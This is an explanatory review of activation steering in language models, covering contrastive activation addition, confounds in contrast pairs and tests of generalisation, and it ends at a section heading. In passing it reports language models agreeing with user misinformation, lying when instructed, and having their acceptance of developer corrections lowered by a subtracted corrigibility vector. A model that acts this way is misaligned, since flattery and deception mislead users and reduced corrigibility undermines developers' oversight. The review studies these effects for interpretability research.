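# Activation steering: testing whether it generalises and whether it changes how a model computes

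## What activation steering is and what is disputed about it

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state while it processes text. It doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Different lists can make a model agree with its user more readily, refuse more requests, or keep bringing up weddings. The model returns to its normal behavior when the list is no longer added. Few people dispute that steering can change a model's output. They disagree about how well the effect carries over to questions unlike the ones used to produce the list, and about how much it changes the way the model computes its answers.

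### From text to the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's numbers separately. GPT-2-XL, the 2019 OpenAI model used in the first language experiments with activation steering, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token.

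Each layer adds its result to what it receives. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and the list of numbers it holds at one layer and position is an activation. At first, an activation represents little more than the identity of a word, but some layers later it also depends on the text so far. For example, the activation at the token "bank" will differ depending on whether the passage has been about rivers or loans.

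After the last layer, the model converts the final activation at the last position into one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token *z* is then

P(z) = exp(logit of z) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

so the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

### Making a steering vector and adding it

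Steering steps in between two layers. If h is the activation there, v the steering vector and c a coefficient that sets the strength, the model carries on with

h' = h + c·v

Researchers usually compute v from contrast pairs, each made up of two texts that ideally differ only in the behaviour of interest. In a toy model with three numbers per activation, suppose the text showing the behaviour in the first pair gives (4, 1, 2) and its partner gives (2, 1, 3), a difference of (2, 0, −1). The second pair gives (5, 7, 1) and (3, 7, 0), a difference of (2, 0, 1). The mean difference is v = (2, 0, 0). If a new prompt has activation (1, 5, −2), then at c = 1.5 the steered activation is (1, 5, −2) + 1.5·(2, 0, 0) = (4, 5, −2), and the remaining layers compute from that.

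Whoever applies a steering vector has to choose the layer, the token positions and the coefficient. The coefficient sets the steering strength and matters a good deal, so any claim that a vector works applies to a particular strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved for a simplified model that as the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, with tokens outside the target concept peaking earlier.

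The method grew out of work on a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. Early in 2023, Alexander Turner and collaborators subtracted a "cheese vector" from its activations, and the network ignored the cheese. They then tried the same technique on GPT-2-XL, first in an online post and then in a paper. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) called the technique activation addition and built each vector from a single pair of prompts. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" made the model complete "I hate you because" with compliments. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. They searched for an hour without finding a vector for speaking French. "Anger" minus "Calm" made completions angrier, but the same pair in lowercase had very little effect.

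*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, December 2023) computed the vector from many pairs instead of relying on one, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Each pair was a multiple-choice question with the answer letter filled in, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. CAA takes the difference between the activations at the two letters, averages it across pairs, and adds the result at every position after the user's prompt. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility (here, accepting changes that its developers want to make to it) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little effect on the same kind of test, where the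 average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, October 2026) still described the mean difference as the de facto standard.

### The two claims

The first claim is that subtraction isolates the model's representation of a behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues reasoned that because only the answer varies within a pair, taking the difference does this "while canceling out other confounding variables". If they are right, the vector contains nothing specific to the questions it came from, so it cannot be overfitted to them. But the reasoning depends on the quality of the pairs, because anything else that varies with the answer also remains after the subtraction.

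The second claim is that editing an activation in a middle layer acts on something closer to a concept than to a word, because that activation is computed from the whole context. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering on top of fine-tuning helped more with free-form answers than with multiple choice, and suggested this may be because CAA works by "steering existing learned representations of behaviors". Turner and colleagues hoped for more. They imagined a model that had learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, but had seen no training text that was both eloquent and mathematical. Perhaps no prompt would get eloquent mathematics out of this model, but an edit to the activations might "simultaneously activate the circuitry" for each. In 2023 Turner was openly unsure what steering could do, and described possibilities ranging from superficial edits of style to switching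 a model's priorities on and off.

Either of the two claims could be true without the other. For example, a politeness vector without confounds might only make "please" more likely, while a vector with many confounds might still reorganise the computation in later layers.

### What "generalises" can mean

Evaluators have reported at least four different things under this word, and they are not equally hard to achieve.

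The easiest form of generalisation is success on new items of the same kind. Panickssery and colleagues tested each vector on 50 questions that they had not used to build it, in the same two-option format. A vector that had captured a quirk of the format could still pass this test.

The next test of generalisation keeps the question the same but changes the wording around it. The same experiments included system prompts, standing instructions placed before the conversation, that told the model to show the behaviour or its opposite. With no system prompt, the corrigibility vector added 0.26 to the probability of the corrigible answer. Under an instruction to behave incorrigibly, it added 0.06. The vector for cooperating with other AI systems added 0.21 under the opposing instruction and 0.17 with no instruction, so even this modest form of generalisation depends on the behaviour.

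Changing the answer format is a more demanding test of generalisation. For this test, the CAA experiments removed the answer options, let the model write freely, and used GPT-4 to rate how strongly each reply showed the behaviour. Steering moved the ratings in the intended direction for all seven behaviours.

The hardest grade of generalisation is transfer to a new task. In an early case, the 2023 post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* built a vector from 5,000 pairs of opinion questions in which the model either agreed or disagreed with the user. It then tested the steered model on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite popular misconceptions. Subtracting the vector improved the score, and adding it made the score worse. With the vector added, the model said that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you, and with it subtracted,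 the model said you would be fine.

A steering vector overfits here if it succeeds at one grade of generalisation but fails at the next. A vector averaged over hundreds of pairs is unlikely to overfit to single questions, but it can easily overfit to their format, topic or task. Kocielnik and colleagues found a clear example using two gambling tasks, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon. Vectors built from a model's own choices in one task strongly shifted its choices in that task, but had only 7% of that effect in the other.

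Researchers still dispute whether steering does well at the harder grades. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that a single honesty direction carried over to four unfamiliar settings, including a social deduction game and a test in which the model is instructed to lie, where honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2%. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (ICLR 2026) reports that a rival method that edits the model's weights often generalises further. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that steering's effects vary greatly between behaviours and are often unreliable or even counterproductive.

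### Three meanings of "surface-level"

Critics who call steering surface-level do not all have the same complaint.

One complaint is that a steering vector acts like an extra word in the prompt. Adding a wedding vector would then take more work than typing "wedding" and have much the same effect. Steering could still change the output a great deal, as a word in a prompt can, but it would offer little that prompting does not.

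Another reading is that the vector only raises the logits of certain output words. On this reading, it passes through the residual stream mostly unchanged and makes "wedding" likelier at the end, whatever the rest of the model is doing. One GPT-2-XL experiment seems to fit. Adding the wedding vector at the very end of "I went up to my friend and said" made "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer" the five most likely next tokens. These tokens make sense after "wedding" but not after "said", so the result fits the extra-word reading at least as well, and telling the two apart takes a separate test.

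Good transfer does not rule this complaint out. The 2023 sycophancy post includes nine TruthfulQA examples, and in three of them the answer with the vector added begins "The answer is, of course". Glib answers score poorly on this benchmark, so some of the lower score could come from the vector making a stock phrase more likely, even if flattery and falsehood share no mechanism.

The remaining criticism is that steering changes a model's statements but not its decisions. Kocielnik and colleagues compared answers to personality and risk questionnaires with choices in the two gambling tasks, with the same vectors applied. Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality shifted questionnaire answers clearly more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but did so for actual choices in none of 40. A steered model would describe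 itself as a thrill-seeker but turn over about as many cards as it did without steering.

### Saying which computation changed

Advocates also defend steering on the grounds that it changes the model's computation. Taken literally, this is true of any edit before the last layer, including a useless one. Suppose the layer after the toy activation (1, 5, −2) adds 1 to the third number if the first number is above 6, and does nothing else. Without steering, it adds nothing. At c = 1.5, the activation is (4, 5, −2) and the layer still adds nothing, but the activation leaving it is different because the residual stream carries the added vector along. At c = 3, the layer itself behaves differently, because the first number reaches 7 and the layer adds its 1, giving (7, 5, −1).

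The same bookkeeping works for a real model:

steered final activation = unsteered final activation + c·v + the sum of changes in later layers' outputs

The vector's direct effect is the part of its influence that reaches the output through the c·v term alone, and its mediated effect is the part that works through the last term. Finding a mediated effect shows little by itself, because adding almost any vector to a real network, even a random one, slightly disturbs the later layers. The claim that steering changes how a model computes therefore has no content until someone specifies which computation should have changed and what it should do after the edit.

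Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, propose a strict standard, which is that the model must use the edited value in its next step. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 5 and an edit is meant to change it to 7. The model should then answer 10 if the next instruction is "add 3" and 14 if it is "double it". An edit that only pushes the model towards "10" will give 10 in both cases. They trained models to track the state of a small algebraic puzzle, changed one stored value inside the model without touching the visible text, and checked the next step. In the two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, against about 2% for comparison edits of the same kind elsewhere in the activation. This shows that an activation edit can change what a model computes from,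 but whether an ordinary steering vector does so has to be tested for each vector.

Each meaning of "surface-level" calls for its own test:

| The complaint | The test that bears on it | What would count against the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| It acts like an extra word | Add only the word's embedding, or put the word in the prompt, and compare | The steering vector has effects that neither of these reproduces |
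| It only raises certain output words | Apply the vector after the last layer, so that no later layer can respond | The effect disappears there but is present when the vector goes in earlier |
| It changes talk and not decisions | Measure stated attitudes and actual choices under the same vector | Choices move too, in a task that did not supply the vector |

Transfer tests mainly test the first claim, that subtraction isolates the behaviour. A vector can pass at all four grades of transfer just because of its effect on a handful of output words, and a vector that changes a later computation may do so only for questions phrased like those in its contrast pairs.

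## What subtracting paired activations removes and what it leaves in

Panickssery and colleagues relied on subtraction to cancel whatever the two texts share, which works even with a single pair. Features that change along with the behaviour are harder to remove, because collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't cancel them.

### The cancellation argument as algebra

Suppose that the two activations in pair *i* are sums of separate contributions:

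positive activation = sᵢ + b + mᵢ + kᵢ⁺ + eᵢ⁺

negative activation = sᵢ + kᵢ⁻ + eᵢ⁻

Here sᵢ is the content the two texts share, such as the topic of the question, and b is what the behaviour adds on average. The interaction mᵢ is the amount by which the behaviour's contribution in this particular pair departs from b. The k terms stand for other features that can differ between the two texts, such as the answer letter or the tone, and the e terms are random noise. Subtracting gives

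differenceᵢ = b + mᵢ + (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) + (eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻)

and the steering vector is the average of these differences over n pairs.

Subtracting paired activations removes the content they share exactly, but the noise only shrinks as the differences are averaged over more pairs. If the noise is independent from one activation to the next, with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each coordinate, then averaging over n pairs leaves noise of about σ·√(2/n) in each coordinate of the vector. So 100 pairs leave a tenth of the noise that one pair does, and halving it again takes 400 pairs.

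Whether the k terms average out depends on the pairs. If a feature is equally likely to appear on either side of a pair, it averages out like noise. A feature that always accompanies the behaviour is a confound. It adds the same amount to every difference, so averaging over more pairs does not reduce it.

This assumes that the contributions add up, which they may not in a middle layer, because earlier layers have already combined the question with the answer. For example, a model might represent flattery about politics differently from flattery about arithmetic. That difference is part of mᵢ, so subtraction leaves it in. If every pair is about politics, the average will include whatever is specific to political flattery, and the vector can overfit to the topic even though the topic's own contribution has cancelled.

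### A toy case with three coordinates

In a toy example, each activation has three coordinates, for topic, sycophancy and answer letter, and the letter coordinate is +1 for A and −1 for B. The sycophantic answer is A in every contrast pair. Subtracting the negative activation, (5, 0, −1), from the positive one, (5, 1, 1), gives (0, 1, 2). This removes the topic, but leaves a letter component twice as large as the sycophancy component, and averaging over a thousand pairs like this one would give the same result.

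When somebody uses this vector on a question whose sycophantic answer is B, the sycophancy coordinate pushes the model towards B and the letter coordinate pushes it towards A. If the model gives the two coordinates similar weight, the letter coordinate has the larger effect, and a vector meant to increase sycophancy makes the sycophantic answer less likely.

The remedy is to swap the letters in half of the pairs. A swapped pair has the activations (5, 1, −1) and (5, 0, 1), and its difference is (0, 1, −2). Averaging equal numbers of both kinds gives (0, 1, 0), which is sycophancy alone. Assigning the letters at random works nearly as well, since it turns the confound into noise. With 100 pairs, the letter coordinate would typically end up about 0.2 away from zero. (Real models are less tidy, and some letter bias persists in them even after balancing.)

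Balancing has a blind spot, though. Suppose that sycophancy counts for 1.5 when the answer is A and only 0.5 when it is B:

| Sycophantic answer | Positive activation | Negative activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1.5, 1) | (5, 0, −1) | (0, 1.5, 2) |
| B | (5, 0.5, −1) | (5, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, −2) |
| Average | | | (0, 1, 0) |

The average is the same clean-looking vector as before, but it fits neither kind of question. At a coefficient of 1, it moves an honest activation to a sycophancy of 1, which is too little when the answer is A and too much when it is B. Averaging hides the interaction without removing it from the model. If the values were 2.5 for A and −0.5 for B, the average would still be 1, but on every B question the vector would push away from the sycophantic activation.

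### Whether the pairing matters

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

average of (positive − negative) = average positive − average negative

Once the texts are chosen, changing which positive is paired with which negative doesn't change the vector, as long as all pairs carry equal weight. Braun (2025) points this out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) states the equal-weight condition. Writing contrast pairs still matters because it puts the same questions on both sides, so their topics cancel exactly. If the positives and negatives come from different questions, the topics average out at the same 1/√n rate as noise, provided that both sides draw on the same mix of questions. If the positives are mostly about politics and the negatives are mostly about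 cooking, topic becomes a confound.

This fits a result that Turner cited in 2023 in the comments on *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Liu and colleagues had built vectors from positive and negative examples drawn independently, and Turner took the result as evidence that matched pairs aren't crucial. Another commenter had thought the method worked with few examples because it used contrast pairs, but changed their mind for at least some cases. By the algebra above, matched and unmatched vectors estimate the same quantity, so they should converge with enough examples.

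The noise can still be considerable when there are few examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives an idea of its size, though for gradients (the weight changes that training on a piece of text would make) rather than activations. Comparing two conditions on the same probe gave an effect size of 0.50, while treating the same measurements as two independent samples gave 0.08.

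There is also disagreement about whether to subtract at all. Turner and colleagues reported that adding "Love" minus "Hate" worked better than adding "Love" alone. A commenter on their original post asked for the evidence and ran a small blind trial comparing the two, each multiplied by five. Completions made with "Love" alone were rated more loving 15 times and those made with the difference 12 times, and each was rated more coherent 13 times. These ratings are one person's judgement and are close to chance. The researchers replied that their evidence came from other prompts early in testing and that they had no experiment to cite.

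The same commenter suggested why subtraction might help where it does. Activations probably contain a large constant offset that has nothing to do with the text, and subtracting any second text would remove it. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, worked this idea out. In GPT-2 models, the mean of the activations at a given layer is far from zero. Call this mean the centre. The activation for "Love" is then roughly love + centre, and the subtraction does two jobs:

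(love + centre) − (hate + centre) = love − hate

Subtracting activations for hate from activations for love removes the centre they share, but it also adds a push away from hate. If the model represents hate as the exact opposite of love, this push just doubles the vector, but if the two are separate features, the vector steers with both at once. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* distinguishes contrasts with an opposite from contrasts with an absence, in which the reference texts lack the attribute. A researcher who wants to steer towards love without also steering away from hate should subtract activations for neutral text.

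To see what the centre does, ojorgensen averaged activations from a middle layer of GPT-2-XL over 200 generated stories in each of several genres, then listed the output words each average pointed to most strongly. The averages for fantasy, science fiction and sport shared seven of their top eight words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With the centre subtracted, the fantasy average gave "Elven", "warrior" and "enchantment", and the science fiction average gave "interstellar" and "asteroid". The sport average gave an incoherent list beginning with "swirling" and "clenched". It gave "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard" only after ojorgensen subtracted the average of stories from mixed genres, presumably because the centred sport vector still contained features common to stories. The evidence is word lists and a few sample completions, and ojorgensen says that a systematic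 experiment was still missing. Still, it makes it plausible that much of the benefit seen in 2023 came from subtracting the centre, which doesn't require a paired activation.

One way to make the matching affect the result is to match activations after collecting them and use some more than once. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) collects activations at every token of two sets of responses and pairs each positive activation with the negative one closest to it in direction. The reasoning is that an activation contains information about its own token and the context, so subtracting a close neighbour should leave mainly the difference in context. A negative activation can be paired with several positives, and others may never be used. Suppose two positives have topic 5 and two negatives have topics 5 and 9. The ordinary mean difference would contain a topic component of −2. Matching both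 positives with the first negative gives a topic component of 0. Matching this way can remove a confound in the datasets, but only if the negatives include close enough neighbours.

### What the theory of mean differences proves

Two results explain why the mean difference works as well as it does, and neither depends on the pairs being free of confounds.

In a December 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose proved a result about δ, the difference between the mean activations of two labelled groups. Suppose a model computes a score for some concept from an activation x as β·x + α, where β is an unknown list of weights, α is a constant and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Belrose assumed only that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess, and showed that β·δ must then be greater than zero. The result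 holds even if the labels are noisy and the model's concept is only correlated with the one the researcher had in mind.

To prove this, suppose β·δ were zero or negative. The positive examples would then have an average score no higher than that of the negatives. For the usual measures of prediction error, replacing every score with its group's average cannot increase the total error. Replacing both group averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because this raises the positives' scores and lowers the negatives', or leaves both unchanged. Every example then has the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the model's score, which contradicts the assumption.

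Adding a multiple of δ to an activation therefore moves the score the right way for every permitted β. Any other direction has a part perpendicular to δ, and some permitted β points against that part strongly enough to move the score the wrong way. Belrose called the mean difference "worst-case optimal" in this sense. If β is known, steering along it can have more effect for an edit of the same size.

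The theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect, so the effect may be tiny, and it assumes that the model reads the concept linearly. The guarantee also covers confounds that predict the labels. In the toy dataset where the sycophantic answer is always A, a score that depends only on the letter, with β = (0, 0, 1), predicts the sycophancy labels perfectly and so meets Belrose's assumption. The mean difference (0, 1, 2) raises this score by 2, but raises a pure sycophancy score by only 1. Steering with the mean difference moves all the candidate features, including confounds, so it is a safe choice for someone who doesn't know which one the model uses.

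Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved the other result. They asked which single vector v brings the negative activations closest to their positive partners, measured by the average of

|positive − negative − v|²

The best vector is the mean difference, for any dataset in which the averages are finite, because an average minimises squared error. In the toy case with the interaction, the best vector is (0, 1, 0), and its squared distance from each pair's difference is still 0.5² + 2² = 4.25. Im and Li note that being best on average does not guarantee a good result for a particular input, and that the outcome depends on the quality of the dataset. Their criterion also measures distances between activations, so a vector that does well on it might have little effect on the model's answers.

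They compared four ways of computing a vector on seven behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, choosing each coefficient on separate validation questions. The mean difference gave the intended answer the highest average probability for every behaviour. For corrigibility, that probability was 86%, compared with 79% for a vector taken from a trained classifier and 64% for the first principal component of the differences (the direction along which they vary most).

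The toy case shows how the principal component can go wrong. With balanced letters, the differences are (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, −2). They vary only in the letter, so this method would return the letter and discard the sycophancy. Averaging has the advantage of keeping the sycophancy and cancelling the letter, but it cancels only features that someone has balanced.

### What a sycophancy vector contains

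A designer can swap the answer letters across pairs because a sycophantic answer can have either letter. Agreement is harder to remove, because a sycophantic answer agrees with the user by definition. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for agreeing and another for deferring to the user against one's own view. In the opinion pairs behind the 2023 sycophancy vectors, the sycophantic answer is (1, 1), the other answer is (0, 0), and the difference is (1, 1). More pairs like these won't separate agreement from deference, but examples in which the model agrees because the user is right can. Those have the activation (1, 0), and subtracting it from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), which is deference alone.

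*Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* reported signs of this mixture in the Llama 2 chat model. Subtracting the vector occasionally produced factual errors, which the post attributed to "a correlated increase in disagreeableness". For example, when asked whether all positive numbers are positive, the model answered correctly with the vector added, but with the vector subtracted it said no and brought up "neutral" numbers. However, the post acknowledges that the unsteered model also said no, so subtracting the vector left an existing mistake uncorrected.

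The post has better evidence than that example. When likely words were read off from the layers after the edit, adding the vector favoured words about agreement, while subtracting it favoured words about disagreement, truth and honesty. The vector also seemed to affect whether the model gave an opinion at all. When a self-described environmental scientist asked about investing more in renewable energy, adding the vector made the model strongly agree, while subtracting it made the model reply that an assistant can't provide personal opinions. A test that only counts agreement would score that reply as a reduction in sycophancy, even though declining to give an opinion is neither honest disagreement nor flattery.

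A commenter on the earlier sycophancy post suggested another confound. Each prompt described the user before asking the question, so the vector might just control how much attention the model pays to the earlier text. The author thought this unlikely because the vector pointed towards "agree" and away from "truth" and "honesty" when compared with the activations of generated words. The steered model also tended to say that it would rather sound nice than be correct. This is good evidence that the vector contains something related to agreeing, but it could also affect attention to the earlier text.

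Two years later, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) added the missing examples in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used simple arithmetic and factual claims, some true and some false, and kept only items that the model reliably got right when nobody had stated an opinion. If the model then agreed that 18 − 12 = 5, they counted it as sycophantic agreement; if it agreed that 18 − 12 = 6, they counted it as genuine agreement. They computed a mean difference for each kind of agreement and a third for exaggerated praise of the user.

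They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, up to about layer 10, sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and about 0.07 by layer 25, then recovered somewhat from layer 35 onwards. Praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The model seems to represent agreement in general in its early layers and to separate the two kinds in its middle layers. A vector taken from the early layers would presumably increase both kinds, however carefully someone chose the pairs.

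Steering confirmed that the difference affects the output. Vennemeyer and colleagues used questions based on TruthfulQA in which a user suggests an answer. The unsteered model went along with misinformation 49.8% of the time. Subtracting the sycophantic agreement vector lowered this by 4.5 percentage points and changed genuine agreement by only 0.2 points. The vector therefore separates the two kinds of agreement well, but its effect is small and required a coefficient of 32, whereas a coefficient of 4 had changed behaviour strongly on the synthetic questions.

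They also used Belrose's theorem to explain why earlier vectors had worked without making this distinction. A vector built from coarse labels overlaps with every feature that predicts those labels, so it can shift several kinds of sycophancy together, and honest agreement as well.

Whether it does so is less clear. An early abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* claimed that it does. The study compared a CAA sycophancy vector with vectors for general roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had built from a model's responses as it played each role. According to the abstract, the role vectors reduced sycophancy and, "unlike CAA", kept the model accurate when the user was right. This looked like an effect of the confound that subtraction leaves in.

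The current version of *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) no longer makes the claim. The paper had tested Qwen 3 32B on eight true and eight false statements from a user and scored the replies by keyword. CAA got 9 out of 16, against 12 for the unsteered model, 13 for Skeptic and 14 for Judge. But the keyword scorer had marked correct answers as wrong. For instance, when the model under CAA explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the scorer recorded this as hedging. When an AI reviewer checked whether each reply contained the correct fact, all four got 16 out of 16.

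That removes the evidence against CAA but provides little evidence in its favour. Sixteen easy facts that the model already knows would reveal only a very strong tendency to disagree. A vector could easily contain some disagreeableness without making the model deny that 2 + 2 = 4. The reviewer also knew which vector had produced each reply, and more than two thirds of the saved replies in the whole set had reached the storage limit, so their endings may be missing.

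The comparison is more informative about whether there is a single sycophancy direction. Kelkar and colleagues also used a separate set of philosophy questions, which they showed in both answer orders because Gemma 2 27B chose option A 93% of the time. On these questions, the vectors for the three critical roles averaged 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Yet every role vector had a cosine similarity between -0.17 and 0.17 with the CAA vector, so very different vectors can lower the same score. They may still share a mechanism, as Kelkar and colleagues point out, since even a small shared component could have a large influence on later layers.

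### Checking whether the pairs agree

An average hides how much the differences vary from pair to pair. Joschka Braun and colleagues examined the differences individually in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and Braun extended the work in a master's thesis dated June 2025 and posted publicly in February 2026. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 sets of two-option questions, each set about a different behaviour or attitude. For each set, they built a CAA vector from 250 pairs, measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the vector, and then steered the model on 500 other questions.

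Braun's thesis also compared the length of a typical difference with that of the steering vector, which is the average of the differences. When differences point in many directions, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, although the differences themselves were of similar length across datasets.

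These ratios can be converted to angles. The components of the differences along the vector average to the vector's length, so if all the differences are about R times as long as the vector, their average cosine similarity with it is about 1/R. A ratio of 2 gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees, and a ratio of 4 gives 0.25, or about 76 degrees. The vector is therefore a rough summary of any single pair, even in the datasets where steering works best.

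The vector is still a stable summary of the pairs. Braun compared vectors built from random subsets with one built from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These results roughly match the 1/√n rule. At a ratio of 4, the expected similarity is 1/√(1 + 15/n), which gives 0.93 for 100 pairs, 0.95 for 150 and 0.25 for a single pair. Using a couple of hundred pairs therefore removes most of the noise and leaves whatever the pairs consistently contain.

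Steering had larger average effects on datasets whose activation differences pointed in similar directions. These datasets also had fewer anti-steerable inputs, meaning inputs that the vector pushes the wrong way. The share of anti-steerable inputs ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six least steerable datasets, about half the inputs were anti-steerable, and some ways of building the vector produced a negative average effect.

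The toy case with the interaction suggests why. Its two differences have similarities of 0.6 and 0.24 with their average, so the check reveals a disagreement that isn't visible in the clean-looking vector (0, 1, 0). However, Braun's evidence is correlational and comes from one model. The thesis suggests that agreement and steerability may both result from the model having a single consistent direction for the behaviour.

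Braun found the same pattern with a measure of separation, which is the gap between the average positive and average negative activation along the steering vector, divided by the spread of the activations. Where the two groups overlapped, steering was less reliable. They overlapped much less along directions chosen by a classifier, but this is weak evidence that the model distinguishes the behaviour in some other direction, because the overlap was measured on the same 1,000 activations that the classifier had trained on. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with that many coordinates a classifier can usually separate 1,000 points perfectly even if their labels are random.

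The check cannot detect a confound that is the same in every pair. In the toy dataset where the sycophantic answer is always A, every difference is (0, 1, 2), so the pairs agree perfectly, but the vector mostly represents the answer letter. Swapping the letters in half of the pairs removes the letter component from the vector. It also lowers each difference's similarity with the vector to 0.45, so the pairs look worse on this check even though the dataset is better.

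Something similar seems to have happened with real prompts. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt. Some filled in the answer letter, as CAA does, and others put instructions or worked examples before the question to encourage the behaviour in one prompt of each pair and discourage it in the other. Instructions made the differences between paired activations much more consistent, probably because an instruction repeated across pairs contributes the same difference every time. For the two types that had an instruction and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a similarity of at least 0.95 to the full vector for most datasets. But no prompt type clearly steered more reliably than the others, and depending on the type, between 29% and 43% of all inputs moved the wrong way.

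Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun concluded that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training prompts are unlikely to fix this. That may be right for these datasets, but all seven prompt types used the same underlying questions, so a confound in the questions would have affected every vector. Braun also tested every vector in the plain two-option format, which may have favoured vectors built from filled-in letters.

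## Testing whether a steering vector works beyond the data it came from

If subtracting paired activations isolates a behaviour, the resulting vector should still work when the questions, the wording around them and the task change. Tuning the vector on the test questions can make it seem to transfer when it doesn't. A vector can also fail in a new setting because that setting is hard to steer with any vector, and this can be mistaken for overfitting.

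### Splitting the data and choosing the settings

The evaluator first divides the questions about a behaviour into a set for building the vector, a validation set for choosing the layer and the coefficient, and a set for the final test. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) put 40%, 10% and 50% of the questions in these sets, respectively.

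The validation set matters because a model with 32 layers offers 32 chances of a lucky result. Panickssery and colleagues chose the best layer using the same 50 questions they used to report their results, so their multiple-choice effects are probably too large. The error is likely to be small, because Tan and colleagues used separate validation questions and also chose layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Tan and colleagues then repeated the search on the datasets where steering had worked worst. The best layer hardly changed, so the choice of layer doesn't explain why those vectors failed.

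For free text, the coefficient needs an upper limit, because strong steering produces gibberish. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried two layers and whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5. They kept the combination that expressed the trait most strongly while an AI judge still rated the text at least 75 out of 100 for coherence, then searched nearby coefficients in steps of 0.1. They tuned on five questions from the set they had used to build the vector, so the layer and coefficient suit the data the vector came from. Retuning the coefficient for each new task is an easier test, because it only checks whether any strength works there.

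### Measuring steerability

Tan and colleagues ran each test question at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the logit difference each time and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the steerability.

For example, suppose that a vector built in a new setting gives average logit differences of −1.0, 0.4 and 1.4 there at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. The slope is 1.2. A vector transferred from elsewhere gives −0.7, 0.4 and 1.1, for a slope of 0.9. (The middle values have to match, because neither vector does anything at a coefficient of 0.) Then

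relative steerability = 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75

so the transferred vector does three quarters of what a native vector can do.

If a vector's steerability falls from 2 in its original setting to 0.9 in a new one, it has kept only 45% of its effect. That percentage doesn't show whether the vector overfitted or the new setting resists steering. Relative steerability distinguishes the two. The 7% that Kocielnik and colleagues found for their gambling vectors is also a comparison with the original setting, so on its own it doesn't show which explanation applies.

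For these ratios, Tan and colleagues rescaled all the vectors for a dataset to the same length, since a longer vector would otherwise look better just for being longer. They also left out settings where the native vector had a steerability below 0.25, because dividing by a number close to zero mostly gives noise.

A vector can also have a positive average slope while lowering the odds of the intended answer on many questions. Suppose that a vector has slopes of 3, 3, −1 and −1 on four questions. Its average slope is 1, the same as for a vector with a slope of 1 on every question. But at a coefficient of 1, it multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 20 on two of the questions and by about 0.37 on the other two. An evaluator should therefore report the share of anti-steerable inputs, which is half in this example, along with the average.

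The evaluator can then change the prompt, the answer format and the task, preferably in that order and one at a time. If all three change at once and the vector fails, the evaluator cannot tell which change caused the failure.

### Forty datasets and an unexpected letter bias

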